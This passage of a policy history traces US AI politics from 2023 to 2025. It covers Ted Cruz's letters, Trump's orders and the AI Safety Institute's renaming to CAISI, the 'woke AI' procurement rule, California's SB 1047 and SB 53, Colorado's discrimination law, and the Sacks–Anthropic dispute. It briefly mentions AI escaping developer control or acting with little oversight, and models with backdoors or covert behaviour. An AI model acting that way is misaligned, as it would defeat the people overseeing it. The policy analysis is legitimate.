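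In the six recommendations, the network's best-placed experts asked Congress for controls on computing clusters, dangerous models and DNA. None of the recommendations mentions discrimination, misinformation or political speech, which bears on the claim that AI safety has a progressive agenda.

Cruz had a stronger case about RAND's broader interests. His letter listed two Department of Homeland Security contracts, one from September 2021 for research on which of the department's missions were vulnerable to false information, and one from June 2022 for a research agenda on countering it. A RAND paper of April 2024 on generative AI suggested that the government might set requirements for "basic content moderation regimes", for example by making AI platforms filter users' prompts and models' responses. This was very close to what conservatives feared, and RAND had helped to draft the AI order.

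However, two researchers at a large institution wrote the paper, and Alstott was not one of them. Cruz wrote that the individuals shaping AI rules were "the very same ones" who had helped to censor social media, but his letter shows only that they shared an employer. A contract to study misinformation is not censorship, and the letter does not identify any post that was removed because of RAND's work. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI.

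Matheny himself grouped disinformation with weapons when he told lawmakers in April 2023 that large models posed grave risks through cyber weapons, biological weapons and "disinformation campaigns at scale", according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). He may well have been thinking of foreign intelligence services, but a Republican who remembered the Hunter Biden laptop story had reason to be wary of that list.

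### The Centre for the Governance of AI

Cruz's last target that year was the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research group based in the UK. In a Senate Commerce Committee letter of 21 November, he asked Attorney General Merrick Garland whether the group should have registered as a foreign agent. The law he invoked requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign principal to disclose it. The Centre had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and met policymakers in Washington, and that week it was hosting a conference in San Francisco with the UK's AI Safety Institute.

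These facts show that the Centre was foreign and tried to influence American policy. Registration also depends on whether a foreign principal requested, controlled or funded its work, and Cruz had much less evidence of that. He cited research collaborations with the British institute and the joint conference, but working with a partner does not necessarily make an organization its agent. The Centre told FedScoop, in *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*, that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate fully with the authorities if required.

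Cruz also wrote that the Centre "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy". His evidence was that its website listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. The rest of his letter suggests a different focus. The conference was about how companies should handle severe risks from the most advanced models, and the NIST draft that cited the Centre several times was about misuse. Concern about unemployment is also not confined to the left, since Steve Bannon shares it.

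According to the same letter, technocrats and academics define the risks to "safety" as disinformation, bias and damage to the environment. Cruz took these phrases partly from the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which Yoshua Bengio led and the British government backed. The report covers all three, but it also covers cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of control, which Cruz left out. It surveys nearly everything that might go wrong with general-purpose AI, including copyright infringement, and he picked out the parts that sounded progressive.

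But Bengio's team had put them there, under a title about safety. Bengio had warned elsewhere of "epidemics of automated fake news". Some of the field's most respected people had connected AI safety with policing misinformation before Cruz did.

Cruz had a stronger case against Europe. The European Union's AI Act, which he quoted, includes the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among the risks it addresses. To apply such a law, someone will eventually have to decide what is false. Cruz objected that the Biden administration had signed an AI treaty alongside the EU without sending it to the Senate. He also objected that it had agreed with Britain to align their methods of testing models, but had not given Congress the text. He inferred that European speech rules would follow. Agreeing on how to test a model for dangerous abilities does not commit anyone to European speech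 law, but Cruz had good reason to want to read the agreement.

### Republicans who wanted stronger oversight

Some of Cruz's Republican colleagues thought the government needed more power over advanced AI than Biden's order gave it. In September 2023, Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal released a framework that called for an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. It would also have let people sue AI companies for harm and denied those companies the protection of Section 230. Hawley evidently did not think regulating AI meant giving progressives control over speech.

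Mitt Romney of Utah was the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard Alstott's testimony, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). In April 2024, he joined Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King in proposing their own framework. It covered only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats from the most powerful models. Developers would have had to notify the government before a very large training run and get a licence before release.

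Romney's plan was much closer in substance to Alstott's recommendations than section 4 was, and it contained nothing like section 7. In December 2024, the same month as the House report on AI censorship, he and his colleagues introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Romney retired from the Senate a few weeks later, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

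## What the Trump administration removed and kept of AI safety policy in 2025

In opposition, Republicans could condemn Biden's AI policy as a whole, but once Trump returned to office in January 2025, his officials had to decide which parts to keep. They stopped requiring reports from AI developers and began removing references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from federal guidance. They kept the tests of whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and called for more research on understanding and controlling advanced AI.

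### The January order and the Paris speech

Almost as soon as he took office, Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models. On 23 January he signed a much shorter replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but did not say what those agendas were or which of Biden's provisions had served them.

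Trump assigned three advisers, including David Sacks, to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's AI order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Sacks, who would later call AI safety a power grab, therefore helped decide how much of Biden's AI safety policy to keep.

The new policy was to maintain American dominance in AI for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. "Human flourishing" echoes the 2024 Republican platform, which promised AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing" (The National, 2026). Testing whether a model would help someone make nerve gas fits easily under national security, but the administration was much less likely to keep guidance on racial disparities in lending.

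Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest account of the administration's thinking on 11 February, at an AI summit in Paris. The first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park, was about AI safety. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future "by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).

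Vance made three of the four claims in about fifteen minutes. On large companies, he said the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those who already dominated the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he argued, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is a more diplomatic version of Andreessen's story about bootleggers, and it is good advice, though Vance did not name a company or a rule.

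Vice President JD Vance accused governments, businesses and nonprofits of using AI to promote a progressive agenda, or what he called "ahistorical social agendas". He cited image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He also objected to censorship, criticizing the European Union's Digital Services Act for making companies police "so-called misinformation". He said it was one thing to stop a predator from preying on a child online and quite another to stop an adult from reading an opinion that the government thinks is false.

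None of these examples involves weapons or loss of control. The pictures came from attempts to make AI show a diverse range of people, and the European law is about content moderation. Vance also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to keep hostile states from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". Near the end he said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window, but focus matters". He was mostly objecting to how much attention safety had received and to the other issues people had attached to it.

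### How the AI Safety Institute lost its name

For a few weeks the AI Safety Institute seemed likely to close. Fortune (2025) reported on 20 February that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of the roughly 3,400 people at NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute. Fortune judged the institute "effectively done for". Its director left that month, and the administration did not take its staff to the AI summit in Paris, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*.

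In early March NIST sent a revised research agreement to members of the institute's consortium, the companies, universities and other organisations that worked with it on measurement standards. Biometric Update reported that NIST told these partners to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The previous agreement had strongly encouraged them to work on finding and fixing discrimination by gender, race, age or economic inequality. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) also found that the campaign against "ideological bias" had begun to affect government scientists and their partners.

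This instruction is the best evidence that officials objected to AI safety itself as well as to the progressive causes around it. If they had opposed only progressive causes, they could have removed "AI fairness", which belongs to AI ethics, and kept "AI safety". But a list of objectives is weak evidence of what researchers go on to test, and the administration soon gave clearer instructions about testing.

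The same week, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group, asked NIST for all communications between the institute's staff and consortium members that contained certain words, the first of which was "misinformation". The group wanted to find out whether the institute had been involved in censorship. The request was a sensible test, because the best evidence about the Biden White House's dealings with Facebook had been emails, and the institute would probably have left emails too if it had pressed AI companies to suppress opinions.

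On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards". He gave no example of the censorship, and his complaint about limits is hard to reconcile with the institute's record, because its tests had been voluntary.

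The tasks the department listed for CAISI are much like those of the old institute. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified tests of whether their models could endanger national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine foreign AI systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

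FedScoop concluded that the body's main role was more or less the same. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission" under a new name. He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards and had good reason to be encouraging, but the list of tasks supports his view.

The department's list does not include the danger that worries many AI safety researchers most, which is people losing control of an AI system. The words "such as" show that the list is not exhaustive, but officials could use the word "demonstrable" to set this risk aside as speculation.

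### What the AI Action Plan removed and kept

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, at the end of the 180 days Trump had allowed. The part that drew the most attention instructed NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", according to the copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

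The instruction was not very precise. Georgetown's CSET, a research centre that Open Philanthropy had funded, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. NIST's separate profile of generative AI, which has passages on "information integrity", fits the instruction much better. The plan seems to object to a kind of document, and to have been written without checking which one contained the words.

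A different section of the plan could have come from an AI safety group. Its authors wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. They recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, work with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on three problems:

- interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer
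- control, which means keeping a system within limits that people have set
- robustness, which means making a model hard to trick or attack

They justified this work on the practical ground that, when lives are at stake, a general cannot rely on a system whose behaviour is hard to predict. Many AI safety researchers study the same three problems because they fear that a future system will pursue aims of its own, but the experiments may be identical whatever the funder's reason.

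The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* also recommended more places to test AI systems, guidelines to help agencies run their own tests, and meetings at least twice a year for officials and researchers to compare methods. Later sections called for investment in biosecurity and for the government to lead in testing the most advanced models for national security risks.

| Subject | Under Biden | Under Trump in 2025 |
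|---|---|---|
| Companies' reports on very powerful models | Required by executive order | Revoked |
| Discrimination and equity | A whole section of the order; encouraged in NIST's research agreement | Order revoked; NIST told to remove the subject from its agreement and framework |
| Misinformation and climate change | Misinformation and environmental damage covered in NIST's voluntary guidance | NIST told to delete references |
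| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Voluntary tests by AISI | Voluntary tests by CAISI |
| Interpretability, control and robustness | Part of the wider research programme | A new DARPA programme recommended |

These choices count against the claim that AI safety's agenda is progressive. Sacks and his colleagues could have abolished the weapons tests and had no political reason to keep them. They evidently thought the tests were still worth having without the parts they considered left-wing. Almost everything they removed on ideological grounds came from AI ethics and from worries about false information.

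The exception is the reporting duty, a central part of Biden's AI safety policy that the administration removed. But America's AI Action Plan justified the repeal of Biden's order by saying it had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This is an ordinary conservative objection to regulation, and a Republican could make it about a rule in any field without believing that the rule is left-wing.

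Even so, the plan gave CAISI one political task, which was to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results where appropriate. The old institute's first published test of an American model, released in 2024, did not examine the model's political opinions. The Trump administration brought this kind of question into the government's AI testing body, though there are good reasons to want to know whether a Chinese chatbot lies about Tiananmen Square.

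### The consortium in 2026

The administration continued to remove the word "safety" while keeping much of the work. In May 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and said the group would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption. The consortium would have six task groups, most of them on how to test and document AI systems.

NIST said it was "restarting" the group on chemical and biological security, so that work must have lapsed. Its return suggests that officials still considered it worthwhile a year after Lutnick's announcement. It is hard to tell how much the consortium had achieved before then. It had grown from about 200 members to about 280, but NIST had not published records of its meetings or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

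Another of the six groups will look for "scalable solutions to misinformation", less than a year after the White House told NIST to delete references to misinformation from its framework. The group works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, and wants to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts. NIST's officials apparently saw that preventing a model from giving an analyst a false answer about a missile site has nothing to do with policing what Americans post online.

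### The order against "woke AI"

On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump also signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he wrote that ideological biases built into AI models "can distort the quality and accuracy of the output". The order tells the heads of federal agencies to buy only large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that follow two principles.

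The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful and to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Under the second, ideological neutrality, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, according to Fenwick's *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan*.

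Suppose a Treasury official asks a chatbot for the strongest case for a wealth tax. A one-sided answer is fine, because the official asked for one. But the developer breaks the rule if it has secretly instructed the chatbot to praise wealth taxes whenever someone asks for a summary of the tax code.

Because the neutrality principle includes the word "intentionally", a company whose model leans left by accident has not broken it. Much of the left lean that researchers have measured in AI models may be accidental, coming from their training text and the preferences of the people who rated their answers. The truth-seeking principle might still cover some of these cases, but only where the model gets a fact wrong.

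The order binds federal agencies and affects developers only through their government contracts, so a company that sells nothing to the government can still offer a progressive chatbot. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025).

The order illustrates its neutral principles with one-sided examples. Michigan Public (2025) reported that it identifies partisan bias with diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism", and calls these "an existential threat to reliable AI". Trump was stretching the word "existential" to cover diversity programmes, as Kamala Harris had stretched it in 2023 to cover disinformation and faulty algorithms.

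On 11 December, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order by issuing *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum signed by the office's director. The seven-page memorandum relies mainly on transparency, according to *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump’s ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order* (Kraus, 2025). Digital Policy Alert noted that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

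Companies that want federal contracts must measure their models' political bias and disclose the results, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. They must also give agencies "sufficient information" to show that a model follows the principles. But agencies should not ask for sensitive technical data such as model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, according to CDO Magazine's *OMB Issues New Guidance to Enforce “Unbiased” AI Across Federal Agencies* (2025). Agencies also have to amend existing contracts. Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for requiring only weak scrutiny of these contracts and for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

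Self-evaluation is a weakness because the choice of test can decide the result. GPT-5.5 later did far better on Anthropic's test than on a stricter one, and a company selling a model to the government would have reason to submit the higher score. In practice, the guidance calls for paperwork but leaves companies a lot of freedom over what to put in it.

### Whether the order is itself censorship

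A commentary from Brookings, a centrist think tank, argued that the plan and its purchasing rule sounded like top-down censorship. It cited Trump's first-term threat to "strongly regulate" social media platforms, "or close them down", when he thought they were silencing conservatives.

The order gives officials a way to pressure AI companies. People disagree about what counts as a neutral answer on abortion or policing, so an official who dislikes a chatbot's answers can hint that its maker may lose a contract. The company may then find it easier to change the model for all its customers than to maintain a separate version for the government. Trump seemed to want something like this. When he signed the order, he encouraged "all American companies" to join him in rejecting "poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal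 dollars* (2025).

Conservatives should recognise the problem because they identified it when Biden's officials pressured Facebook. Those officials also said they were only trying to get the truth to the public.

A clearer case of government pressure came from Missouri two weeks before Trump signed the order. Someone had asked several chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, and some had put Trump last. On 9 July Andrew Bailey, the state's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to demand an explanation. The Jerusalem Post reported that he called the rankings censorship and said Missourians deserved the truth, not "AI-generated propaganda masquerading as fact".

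Bailey suggested that the companies might have broken Missouri's consumer protection law and might lose their Section 230 protection, according to American Thinker's *'Show us the code'* (2025), a conservative commentary on the inquiry. He described Section 230 as a safe harbour for neutral publishers, but it does not require neutrality.

Where a president ranks depends on how much weight someone gives to his policy towards Israel, his remarks about Jews and the people he associates with. Reasonable people disagree about all of these, though Bailey (2025) called the ranking a "seemingly simple question" in his letter to Microsoft. A state can punish a company for lying about what its product does, but it has much less business deciding where a president belongs in such a ranking.

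Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points out a contradiction among Republicans. Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had demanded information from 16 technology companies about whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their AI products. Bailey was complaining, in effect, that the companies had not censored those products enough.

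Missouri was also one of the states that had sued the Biden administration for pressing platforms to remove lawful posts. The 2026 settlement of that case bans threats but does not bind state officials. Under a similar ban, Bailey could still have told the companies that their chatbots were wrong about Trump, but he could not have threatened them with the consumer protection law.

The defence of Trump's order is that a government may choose what it buys. In the order, Trump accepted that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the ...", but said it had a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This argument is strong because a department that uses a chatbot to answer questions, as Veterans Affairs might about benefits, can reasonably insist on correct answers free of political opinion, as it would from a clerk.

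A company can also meet that demand without changing what it sells to everyone else. An instruction to be neutral can make a model's answers seem less slanted, so a vendor could add one to the version that federal employees use. The argument does not support Bailey's case, however, because Missouri was not buying anything. He was using the law to challenge answers that the companies gave to the public.

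Even for federal purchases, a president with different views could use the same defence equally well. A Democrat could keep the truth-seeking principle, replace Trump's examples with vaccine misinformation and climate denial, and require every vendor to show that its model avoided them.

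## The fight over state AI laws and the split on the right, 2024 to 2025

Trump's order against "woke AI" applied only to what federal agencies bought. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so most binding AI rules for private companies came from the states. In the summer of 2025 the tech right tried to stop the states from enforcing those rules, and other Republicans helped defeat the plan.

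### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could cause "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent it. Critical harm included helping someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It also included cyberattacks on infrastructure and crimes an AI committed on its own, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. None of the developers' duties concerned bias, misinformation or political opinions.

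Support for the bill did not follow party lines. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump that July, wrote that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill because of the risk to the public, Fortune (2024) reported. Anthropic also supported it, while Marc Andreessen and OpenAI opposed it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. Chamber of Progress, a left-leaning group funded by technology companies, said the bill had more in common with *Blade Runner* than with the real world.

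The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted against it. Two Republicans voted for it and six did not vote. Senator Scott Wiener's office called the vote bipartisan in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, which was true, although few Republicans supported the bill.

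A Republican who looked at the bill's backers could easily have taken it for one more Californian progressive cause. One sponsor was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, but another was Economic Security California Action, whose director wanted to hold "Big Tech accountable" for its unchecked power. The National Organization for Women and more than 120 Hollywood figures also asked the governor to sign the bill. Yet it contained no rules on discrimination or speech, and its most left-wing item was probably a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers.

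Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to choosing models by their size. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in "high-risk environments" or for critical decisions. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, praised the veto and said that the federal government should handle the issue (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

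In the same message, Newsom praised other AI bills the legislature had sent him, including some on misinformation and deepfakes. He had just signed a law against deceptive election deepfakes, which a federal judge blocked within weeks because it probably violated the First Amendment. Newsom, a prominent Democrat, therefore rejected the AI safety bill but signed one that restricted speech, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI safety and speech restrictions belong to one project.

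### Colorado's law and California's second attempt

In May 2024, Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed Senate Bill 24-205, the kind of law that conservatives had in mind when they complained about progressive AI rules. It covers AI systems that make or strongly influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan, a flat or insurance. Companies that build or use these systems must take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which the law defines as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age or other protected traits.

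Most of the dispute is about the word "impact", which is open to the same objection as "disparities" in Biden's order. Suppose a bank's model ignores race and predicts repayment accurately, but approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of black applicants. A law against only intentional discrimination would allow this, but under a rule about impact the bank may have to justify the gap or look for a model that narrows it. When Polis signed the bill, he complained that it regulated results regardless of intent and asked legislators to improve it. They later postponed its start from February to June 2026.

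Two smaller provisions fit the conservative complaint even better. The law's definition of discrimination excludes using AI to widen an applicant pool to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The law also exempts chatbots that only answer questions, provided their makers have a policy against "discriminatory or harmful" content. It doesn't define "harmful", so the state in effect rewards companies for adopting a vague content rule. This resembles what Andreessen had predicted, though the law was about discrimination, not AI safety.

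California had considered its own bill on AI discrimination in 2024. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew it after a Senate committee narrowed it to employment, according to KQED. Bauer-Kahan also voted for SB 1047, so some politicians support both kinds of law. But the legislature dealt with them separately, so a member could vote for one and against the other, which Republicans in Washington could not do with Biden's order.

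Wiener returned in 2025 with a weaker AI safety bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it that September. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, cyberattacks or other serious crimes by an AI acting with little human oversight, or an AI escaping its developer's control. The law doesn't let the state stop a company from releasing a model.

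| | Colorado's SB 24-205 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like | Mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Who must comply | Companies that build or use AI for these decisions | Developers of the most powerful models, with the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Assess the risk of discrimination, tell people when AI is involved and let them appeal | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers |
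| Rules on chatbots' content | Exempts chatbots whose makers ban "discriminatory or harmful" content | None |

### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 House Republicans added a provision to Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models or automated decisions. The ban would have blocked Colorado's law, but also laws that Republican states had passed to protect children from AI and to stop companies from copying singers' voices. Because a budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, Republicans could have passed the ban without any Democratic votes.

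Opposition grew after the House voted. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia admitted that she had voted for the package without knowing the ban was in it. She called the ban a violation of states' rights and said nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass a law to protect children and saw that the ban would undo it. She told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that she wanted light regulation but that "we don't beta-test on our kids". Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other Republican governors. They said they supported Trump's aim of American dominance in AI, but not a provision that took away their power to protect their citizens.

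Josh Hawley was among the first Republican senators to try to block the ban on state AI laws. He argued that states should be free to try different rules and that AI needed some oversight to protect people's liberties. Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also opposed the ban. Steve Bannon objected because of the tech industry's power, telling the Wall Street Journal, "You just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade."

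Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state is home to the country music industry, decided the outcome. She first agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on children and artists. She abandoned the compromise after Bannon and others complained to her office. She said the provision could let big technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking state ones.

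Blackburn included conservatives on her list because she believed that technology companies were biased against them. That October she complained to Google that one of its models had invented a criminal allegation against her, and she cited this as part of a pattern. Sacks also feared that AI would suppress or smear conservatives, but he worried that governments and activists would pressure AI companies into doing it. Blackburn wanted to regulate the companies partly because she feared they would censor conservatives themselves.

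Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, that removed the ban. The margin overstates how strongly senators opposed the ban. Mark Beall, who lobbies for an AI policy group, told Woolf that everyone had realised the votes for the ban weren't there, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Still, the result shows that a few determined Republicans could block the tech right's main legislative aim while their own party controlled Congress.

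Woolf's title suggests that these Republicans had come round to AI safety in a broad sense, which for him includes worries about children, jobs, copyright and religion as well as catastrophe. Most of the arguments against the ban were about states' rights and children. Greene's remark about what AI might become was one of the few that came close to expressing a fear of losing control of AI.

### Sacks and Anthropic

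Three months later, Sacks blamed the state laws on Anthropic. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company and its head of policy, had published an essay based on a talk at a conference in Berkeley. In it, he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and argued that companies should be open about what they were building and listen to people's fears.

On 14 October 2025 Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

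Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and would have preferred a national standard, but had backed SB 53 because Congress moved slowly. He compared the law's disclosures to the labels on food and medicine.

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, then called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Sacks answered that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. SB 53, the law Anthropic had championed, has no rules about what a model may say on politics, race or similar subjects. Sacks's phrase would fit Colorado's law much better.

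Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a long statement. He noted that Anthropic had publicly praised Trump's AI Action Plan and joined White House projects on health care and education. On bias, he cited research by the conservative Manhattan Institute that found Anthropic's main model less politically slanted than most rivals, and the Stanford and Dartmouth survey in which Americans rated several other companies' models as more slanted. This evidence shows that Anthropic was an odd company to single out for "woke AI", though not that Claude had no slant. Amodei claimed only that the company's models were not "uniquely politically biased".

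On regulatory capture, he replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53 only after legislators exempted all but the largest developers. This addresses Andreessen's bootlegger argument, that big companies want rules because small rivals can't afford to follow them. Under SB 53, Anthropic has to publish a safety plan, but a start-up with revenue of $20 million does not. Most big AI companies also seem not to have seen the law as helping them, since Anthropic was the only major one that publicly backed the bill, and OpenAI said only after it passed that it could "live with it".

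A more careful version of the charge is defensible. Anthropic already published the kind of plans the law requires, so the law probably burdened it less than rivals that had disclosed less. A growing start-up will also face the heavier duties once its revenue passes $500 million, and legislators could lower that threshold. Newsom's argument against SB 1047, that small models can be dangerous too, would support lowering it. These are reasons to watch for amendments, but they fall well short of showing that Anthropic was using fear to crush start-ups.

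Calling Anthropic "principally responsible" for state regulation was a greater exaggeration. The company had opposed the ten-year ban and campaigned for SB 53, but Republican legislators in states such as Texas and Tennessee had written AI laws for their own reasons, and Colorado had passed its law more than a year earlier.

A 404 Media reporter thought that Clark's essay was self-serving and that Amodei had grovelled, and remarked that many critics of the industry would share Sacks's suspicion. But the reporter found that suspicion less persuasive coming from Sacks and Musk, who had gained influence over AI policy by working for the president. Sacks was also a venture capitalist, so he too had a possible interest in which companies the rules would affect.

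### The December order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to get a ban through Congress, this time in the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he used less direct methods:

- The attorney general had to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court.
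- The Commerce Department had to list the most burdensome laws and could deny some federal broadband money to the states that had them.
- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when a state law that makes a company alter a model's truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceiving consumers.
- Sacks and another adviser had to draft a law for Congress that would override state rules but leave alone those on child safety, local data centres and what states buy for themselves.

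Colorado's was the only state law Trump named in the order. He wrote that it might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a different impact on protected groups. The objection has some merit. Suppose a bank's model gives a man a 12% chance of defaulting, and engineers change it to show 9% so that more people in his group qualify for loans. They have made the forecast less accurate for the sake of a more equal result.

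But Colorado's law covers only unlawful impact, and federal discrimination law generally lets a company defend an accurate test that serves a real business need. The bank could also keep its forecasts unchanged and adjust how much risk it accepts from everyone. The law does not require companies to make their models produce false results, though it might push some towards doing so, and Polis's doubts suggest that it needed tighter drafting.

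A draft of the order that leaked in November had also attacked SB 53 as a burdensome law based on speculation about catastrophe, and had repeated Sacks's theory about regulatory capture. We don't know why Trump's staff removed both passages before he signed it. Perhaps they saw that Colorado's law was an easier target, since conservatives will object much more readily to "differential impact" than to a plan to prevent cyberattacks. But the signed order still threatened SB 53, because the Commerce Department could put it on the list.

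Sacks tried to answer Blackburn's side before Trump signed the executive order. He promised that a national policy would not block state laws to protect children, and he argued that the worst threat of AI censorship came from Democratic states and that Republican states could not stop it on their own. The censorship argument is a reasonable case for overriding Colorado's exemption for chatbots that ban "harmful" content, but a weak one for overriding every state, including those that wanted to restrain the companies. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida replied that an executive order could not pre-empt a state legislature, and he kept calling for state AI rules.

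### Why AI safety advocates became the target

It is puzzling that Sacks spent so much effort opposing Anthropic and effective altruists, who like technology more than most of his other opponents do and in many cases use AI all day. Bannon and Hawley were far more hostile to the industry and had just beaten the tech right in the Senate.

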